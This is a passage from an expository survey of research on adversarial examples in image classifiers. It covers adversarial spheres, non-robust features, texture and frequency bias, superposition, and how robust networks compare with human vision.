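In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) looked for the cause of the weakness in the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. They trained a network to tell which of two spheres a point came from. The spheres had the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. The sphere a point lies on determines its correct label exactly, so an attack that stays on that sphere can't change the label, and every point it reaches could have appeared in the training data.

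In 500 dimensions, a ReLU network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. PGD restricted to the inner sphere still found misclassified points at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. This contradicts the idea, popular at the time, that adversarial examples exist only away from the kind of data the network was trained on.

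Gilmer and colleagues then proved a limit for every possible classifier. If it is right on a share p of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest mistake is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is the same function as in randomised smoothing. The squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√500 = 0.045. Whichever direction one calls "up", nearly all points therefore lie close to the equator. The arrangement that keeps mistakes as far as possible from other points is a cap around one pole. To contain 1% of the sphere, this cap has to reach down to 2.33 × 0.045 ≈ 0.10 above the equator, which is close to almost everything. Doubling that distance would require an error rate of about 1.7 in a million.

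The trained networks came close to the limit, so on this task the only way to make them much more robust was to reduce their error rate. A simpler network with squared activations reached a perfect solution after training on 50 million points. When trained on one million points, it made no mistakes on 20 million test points, but most of its 500 coefficients were wrong (the paper gives the number as both 325 and 394). The wrong coefficients cancel out for a typical point, but an attacker looks for points where they don't. When Gilmer and colleagues started training from a perfect solution, adversarial examples reappeared within 1,000 steps, because training lowers the average loss rather than the worst-case loss.

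The limit depends on the data lying on a sphere, and photographs do not. Saeed Mahloujifar and colleagues (2019) estimated the corresponding limit for real image collections and found that it allowed much more robustness than networks had achieved. Adversarial training supports this finding. It lowers clean accuracy but greatly raises robust accuracy, which would be impossible if ordinary image networks were already close to a limit set by their error rate.

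*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives a robust solution even for the spheres, by linking any two points closer than a threshold slightly above √2. Almost all pairs of random points on the inner sphere are about √2 apart, so these points form one large group, while those on the outer sphere stay isolated. Small perturbations don't change this grouping. In high dimensions, standard networks rarely find a solution as good, even with adversarial training.

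### The need for more data

Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues asked how many training examples are needed to learn a robust classifier. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) uses a model with two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, in which each input is y times a fixed pattern plus random noise. Suppose the pattern has 10,000 values, each 1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5.

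A linear classifier that uses a single labelled example as its weights can be accurate on unaltered inputs. The pattern contributes 10,000 to the score of a new input, and noise typically changes the score by about 2,600, so the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every input value by 0.5 can lower the score by 0.5 times the sum of the weights' sizes. The weights are mostly noise, with an average size of about 4.1, so the score falls by about 20,300 and nearly every answer becomes wrong. If the classifier uses the average of 100 examples instead, the average weight size shrinks to about 1.0, so the same attack lowers the score by only 5,000 and nearly every answer stays right.

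*Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), a set of lecture notes, shows that the number of examples needed for robustness grows with √d, where d is the number of input values, while one example is enough for ordinary accuracy. Schmidt's group proved that this gap is not limited to averaging. The success of generated images in adversarial training is consistent with robustness requiring more examples.

In the Gaussian example, though, more data makes even ordinary learning robust, and that has not happened with photographs. CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images, is still easy to fool. The need for extra examples also depends on the kind of data. Robust learning needs none in a second model that Schmidt's group studied, where every value is black or white, because a classifier can remove small changes by rounding each value.

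### Features that people don't use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that adversarial perturbations contain real information about the class they imitate. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

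E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if it stays useful when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature helps predict the correct class on ordinary inputs but becomes unreliable when an attacker makes small changes to them. The average of the weak features in Tsipras's constructed problem is an example. Ordinary training teaches a network to use any feature that improves its accuracy, whether or not it is robust. An attacker can then change the non-robust features to those of another class while leaving the robust ones, which people rely on, unchanged.

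To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels all look wrong:

1. Take a training image, for example of a dog, and choose a target class, for example cat.
2. Use the gradients of an ordinary network to make a small change that causes it to classify the image as a cat.
3. Store the altered image with the label "cat", although a person still sees a dog.
4. Do this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result in the ordinary way, and test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

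The new network scored far above 10% on CIFAR-10's ten classes. If the perturbations were meaningless quirks of the first network, the new one would have learned nothing useful and scored about 10%. The table also gives results for a version of ImageNet reduced to nine broad groups of animals.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Reduced ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
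| Altered images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed target for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row shows the harder test. If every dog is labelled "frog", a network that learns from the visible dog will classify every real dog as a frog. To reach 43.7% accuracy, the network must have relied on the perturbations more often than on the objects.

The group also ran the experiment in reverse. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and changed its pixels until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it as it did to the training image. The new images should contain mainly the features that the robust network uses. An ordinary network trained on them, without any adversarial examples, had good accuracy on clean images and some robustness. When they built the images with an ordinary network instead, a network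 trained on those images had almost no robustness.

This account explains well why adversarial examples made for one network can fool another, because separately trained networks would pick up the same predictive patterns. In a comparison of several architectures, those that learned most from the relabelled images were the easiest to fool with adversarial examples made for another network.

### Replies to the features account

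The online journal *Distill* published a set of replies later in 2019. In one of them, Preetum Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples are just bugs by constructing ones that did not transfer between networks and from which a new network could learn nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept this. They claim only that non-robust features are one cause of adversarial examples, and that these features are enough to keep ordinary networks vulnerable.

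Gabriel Goh checked whether the perturbations also contained robust features of the target class. He found some in the images with random targets but none in those with fixed targets, so the lower figures in the table are more reliable. He also noticed that the definition allows artificial cases, such as the sum of a useful robust feature and a useless non-robust one. Ilyas and colleagues answered that a network trained on such features would not have worked on normal photographs.

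Eric Wallace interpreted the experiment differently. He trained networks only on unperturbed images that another network had misclassified, using the wrong answers as labels, and they still did well on correctly labelled test images. A network's mistakes evidently contain some of what it has learned, so the relabelled set in the original experiment may work partly by passing this on to the new network, as in distillation. Ilyas's group got similar results when the new network had a different architecture, which rules out a simple copying of weights but not this kind of transfer.

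*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) tested the relabelled images with other kinds of training, including methods that learn from images without labels. Robust features remained useful but non-robust ones were of little use, so the paper describes the latter as shortcuts for one type of training. It also found that networks trained on the "robust" images were mostly not robust under AutoAttack. An earlier philosophical reply, *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), discusses whether non-robust features belong to the world or are artefacts of how images and networks process it, though they would predict labels on the usual test images in either case.

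The replies do not overturn the main finding, because small perturbations do contain information that helps to classify new photographs. How much of a network's vulnerability comes from that information is still unresolved.

### Texture and fine detail

Several groups have tried to identify the features that networks use and people ignore. Robert Geirhos and colleagues (2019) made pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with elephant skin. When the answer matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96% of the time, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet chose it 22% of the time. Training on photographs repainted in the styles of different artists, which makes texture unreliable, raised the network's rate of shape choices to 81%.

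Katherine Hermann and colleagues (2020) found that the training images affected networks' preference for texture more than convolution did, even though small convolutional kernels respond to local patterns. Random crops, which often cut an object's outline, increased this preference, while colour distortion, noise and blur reduced it.

Another possible explanation is that networks rely on fine detail that people can't see. Any image can be split into low spatial frequencies, which hold broad areas of light and dark, and high ones, which hold sharp edges and grain. Dong Yin and colleagues (2019) trained a network on ImageNet photographs that kept only the highest frequencies. The pictures looked almost blank to people, yet the network classified more than half of the test images correctly, which is direct evidence for useful features that people can't see. The same group found that adversarially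 trained networks handled high-frequency noise better but fog and low contrast worse. In 2019 Yash Sharma and colleagues fooled adversarially trained ImageNet networks with perturbations made only of low frequencies, so an attack doesn't need fine detail.

Ajay Subramanian and colleagues (2023) added noise to images one frequency band at a time to measure which frequencies people and networks use to recognise objects. People used a band one octave wide, meaning that its highest frequency was twice its lowest. The networks' bands were two to four times as wide, so noise could disrupt the networks at frequencies that people ignore. Bandwidth can't fully explain the networks' weakness to adversarial inputs, because adversarial training made them more robust but also widened their bands.

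### Superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, start from the idea that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with n units can have at most n directions at right angles to one another. If most features are absent from most images, the network can store many more than n features by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

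When the directions of two features overlap, activating one also changes the reading of the other. Suppose one feature's direction overlaps by 0.1 with those of 50 others. Activating one of the others by 0.1 adds 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to the first feature's reading, and the network can learn to ignore amounts that small. An attacker can activate all 50 by 0.1 at once, which adds 0.5. This rarely happens in normal images, because few of the features occur together.

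Gorton and Lewis tested the idea by training 30 small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them, varying how often each feature occurred. The rarer the features, the more of them a network stored and the more easily an attack disrupted its output. The one exception was a dip when the features were arranged in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of stored features, but the resulting networks were often more robust than their remaining superposition would predict.

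Nobody can yet control superposition in a real image network, so Gorton and Lewis measured it indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18 networks that had received different amounts of adversarial training. A sparse autoencoder tries to rebuild a layer's activations from a few features in a large learned dictionary. The autoencoders rebuilt the more robust networks' activations more accurately, as one would expect if these networks had less superposition. In the last stage, PGD images activated 351 features on average, compared with 126 for clean images. The layer sizes that the paper lists, 256 to 2,048 channels, belong to ResNet-50, not ResNet-18, so some detail of this experiment is wrong.

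The ResNet results also fit the account by Ilyas's group. If adversarial training removes non-robust features, the network has fewer features to store and superposition falls, even if attackers never exploited interference. Adversarial images might also activate more dictionary entries because the autoencoder learned from clean images and fits unfamiliar activations badly. Superposition isn't necessary for adversarial examples, because the sign attack also fools linear classifiers, which have no hidden layer in which to store features.

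### Exponential misalignment

Salvatore and colleagues look at all the images that a network confidently puts in one class, whether or not they resemble anything. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class. To sample it, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network gives the class a probability above 90%. They then measure in how many directions the samples vary, using the participation ratio

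(Σλ)² / Σλ²

where the λ's are the variances of the samples along perpendicular directions. Equal variance in three directions and none elsewhere gives 3. Variances of 4 and 1 give 25/17, or about 1.5, because one direction dominates.

The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, but about 10 for real photographs of one class. On ImageNet, the figures were over 130,000 for a ResNet-50 and about 20 for photographs. CLIP gave a similar result, even when the requested description was a string of random letters. Salvatore and colleagues call this mismatch exponential misalignment, because volume usually grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If the cat set fills nearly the whole space of images, every photograph of a dog must lie close to it.

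They compared 18 networks and found that the more robust ones had lower ratios and class sets that lay further from random images. Even the most robust networks had a ratio of about 250. Nearly all the samples looked like noise, but in a few classes with the lowest ratios, some were recognisable as horses, dogs and deer.

The correlation is clear, but a high ratio could be a consequence of the network's fragility rather than its cause. Every sample begins as random noise, which varies about equally in all 3,072 directions. If a network is easy to fool, each noise image needs only a tiny change before the network assigns it to the class, so the finished samples are still mostly noise and the ratio stays near 3,072. The comparison with people is also uneven, because it measured only the set of cat photographs. People would still recognise a cat in a photograph with some added noise, so the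 set of images they accept as cats is much larger.

### Which explanations fit together

Most of these accounts are compatible. In the Gaussian model, a classifier trained on too little data gives weight to noise, and the attacker's small changes add up across those weights as the linear account describes. In the superposition account, the same arithmetic applies to hidden features instead of pixels. A network can store non-robust features in superposition, and these features might include texture and high frequencies.

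Two of the accounts make opposite predictions. In the account based on the spheres, adversarial examples result from the classifier's remaining errors, so better accuracy should bring more robustness. According to Ilyas's group, they result from features that improve accuracy, so removing those features should reduce it. Evidence from photographs favours Ilyas's account, since adversarially trained networks usually lose accuracy on clean images. Researchers also disagree about what a perturbation contains. Ilyas and colleagues think it contains genuine signs of the target class, while Gorton and Lewis think it consists largely of unrelated features that happen to interfere with the target. The relabelling experiment doesn't settle this, because Gorton and Lewis argue that interfering features are also useful and that a new network can learn from them.

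None of the accounts so far depends on convolution. The first detailed measurements of adversarial examples were made on fully connected networks, and the version of CLIP that Salvatore's group tested on full-size images is a transformer. However, Songwei Ge, Vasu Singla and colleagues (2021) found one way convolution can make networks more vulnerable. For example, a linear classifier might have to tell whether a grey 32 × 32 image contains one white dot (+1) or one black dot (−1), with grey counted as 0. If it has a separate weight for each pixel, it can use the dot's pixel alone, and an attacker needs an ℓ2 change of 1 to reach the decision boundary. If it must give the same answer wherever the dot is, all its weights have to be equal, so it can use only the total brightness. The attacker can then reach the boundary by changing each of the 1,024 pixels by 1/1,024, an ℓ2 change of only 1/32.

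Ge and colleagues also found that networks with more shift invariance were less robust on real images. Shift invariance can't be the main cause of the weakness, since networks without built-in shift invariance are also vulnerable, and convolutional networks and transformers reach similar robust accuracy with similar training.

### When people are fooled too

Adversarial examples are defined on the assumption that people would still see the original object. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues (2018) tested this by showing people altered photographs for less than a tenth of a second, followed by a pattern that interrupts further visual processing. The participants then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The researchers had optimised each perturbation against ten networks at once, with changes of up to 32 brightness levels.

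People made more mistakes on these images than on clean ones or on images with the same perturbation turned upside down, so the perturbation did more than add distracting noise. Some of the patterns that fool networks therefore also affect human vision, at least briefly. Bartoldson and colleagues note that perturbations from ordinary networks fool people only when viewing time is limited.

Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo (2023) tested how perturbations computed on ordinary and adversarially trained networks affect people, using the same small ℓ2 budgets for both. Perturbations from ordinary networks hardly changed what people saw, but those from adversarially trained networks often made people report a different object, and the researchers could steer their answers towards a class chosen in advance. Adversarially trained networks evidently share more of the features that people use,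 so an attack on such a network has to change those features. The resulting images would not count as adversarial examples in the usual sense, because their true label has arguably changed.

This creates a problem for robustness tests, which keep the original label. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their record network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team labelled these images correctly about 64% of the time on average, and GPT-4 did so 44% of the time. If people labelled all the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%.

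The team judged an image valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images no longer fitted their labels. In 39% of those, most people made the same mistake as the network, for example seeing a different animal. The rest showed nothing clear. Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%.

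These figures are rough. The three people knew the purpose of the study, and nobody checked whether people can label all of the other 7,371 images. Their accuracy on the clean versions of the 2,629 images was about 25 points higher than on the attacked ones, or near 89%. They would have missed roughly 290 images without any attack, almost a third of the errors in the 90.46% estimate. The attack also targeted the network, so the estimate measures how often the original object remains visible and doesn't show how people would do against an attack designed for them.

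### Images on which robust networks disagree

Reznik and colleagues asked whether robust networks divide images into classes as people do. They used the four ImageNet networks whose AutoAttack scores appear above: the convolutional ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, and the transformers ViT-B/16 and Swin-L. For every pair of networks, they searched for images that the two would confidently put in different classes, for example lion and race car.

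The search used BigGAN, a network that generates pictures from a list of numbers, so the results contain object-like forms instead of noise. An evolutionary algorithm, which needed no gradients, tried 22 candidates at a time for up to 500 rounds. Reznik and colleagues ran the search eight times for each combination of six network pairs and 56 ordered class pairs. This made 2,688 runs, plus a few more where too few pictures qualified. They scored each picture by the lower of the two networks' probabilities for their assigned classes. They kept the best three pictures for each combination, for a total of 1,008 images.

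Sixty people each saw 168 of the images and chose between the two classes, so that ten people judged each image. The majority choice of the other nine predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks, each tested on images designed to make it disagree with another network, predicted it 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is no better than guessing. They did no better on images where all ten people agreed.

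The way the images were selected explains part of this result. The two networks used to select each image prefer different classes, so a person's choice agrees with exactly one of them. The four networks' scores must therefore average about 50%, as they do (51.3%, 50.8%, 49.3% and 48.6%). One network could still have scored well above the others. In a simulation by Reznik and colleagues, a network whose predictions determined the simulated human choices scored 85.5% to 87.9%. The experiment therefore shows that none of the four is much closer to people than the other three. It doesn't show how close they are as a group, because the search keeps only images on which the two networks disagree, and four networks equally close to human judgement would also have scored about 50%.

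Other comparisons in the study avoid this constraint. Each of the four networks agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time on images made for the other three. Another seventeen robust networks, not used in the search, averaged 67.3% agreement with individual participants, while pairs of participants agreed 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree noticeably more with people.

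These figures come from unusual pictures, chosen because they confuse networks of the same general kind. A network could agree with people on nearly all photographs and still score 67% on these. Participants also couldn't answer "neither". The convolutional networks matched people slightly better than the transformers did when the score took confidence into account, but the networks' training also differed, so architecture may not be the reason.

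### Human likeness and robustness in 144 networks

Hoak, Li and McDaniel, in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, looked for a general link between how closely a network resembles human vision and how well it resists attacks. They took 144 networks, most of them convolutional, from Brain-Score, a collection of tests that compare networks with brain recordings and human behaviour. They measured accuracy under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ budgets of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 brightness level. They kept the budgets far below the 4 levels usual for ImageNet because most of the networks had no defence and would have scored near zero at 4.

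Average scores predicted robustness poorly. Similarity to brain recordings explained at most 9% of the differences in robust accuracy between networks, and similarity to human behaviour at most 6%. A third group of scores, which mostly measures accuracy on distorted or unusual images, explained up to 19%. At the largest perturbation budget, none of the three had a statistically significant effect.

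Some of the 105 tests did better. Networks tended to be more robust if they preferred shape to texture when the two conflicted, or if their responses to textures resembled those in V2, an early visual area of the brain. This agrees with the evidence on texture, but Hoak and colleagues calculated 315 correlations, one for each test at each budget, and discussed the strongest. Some would stand out by chance, and even the strongest were only around 0.4. The collection also includes adversarially trained networks, which are much more robust than the rest and may produce much of the pattern by themselves. Training a network to prefer shapes would not necessarily make it harder to attack.
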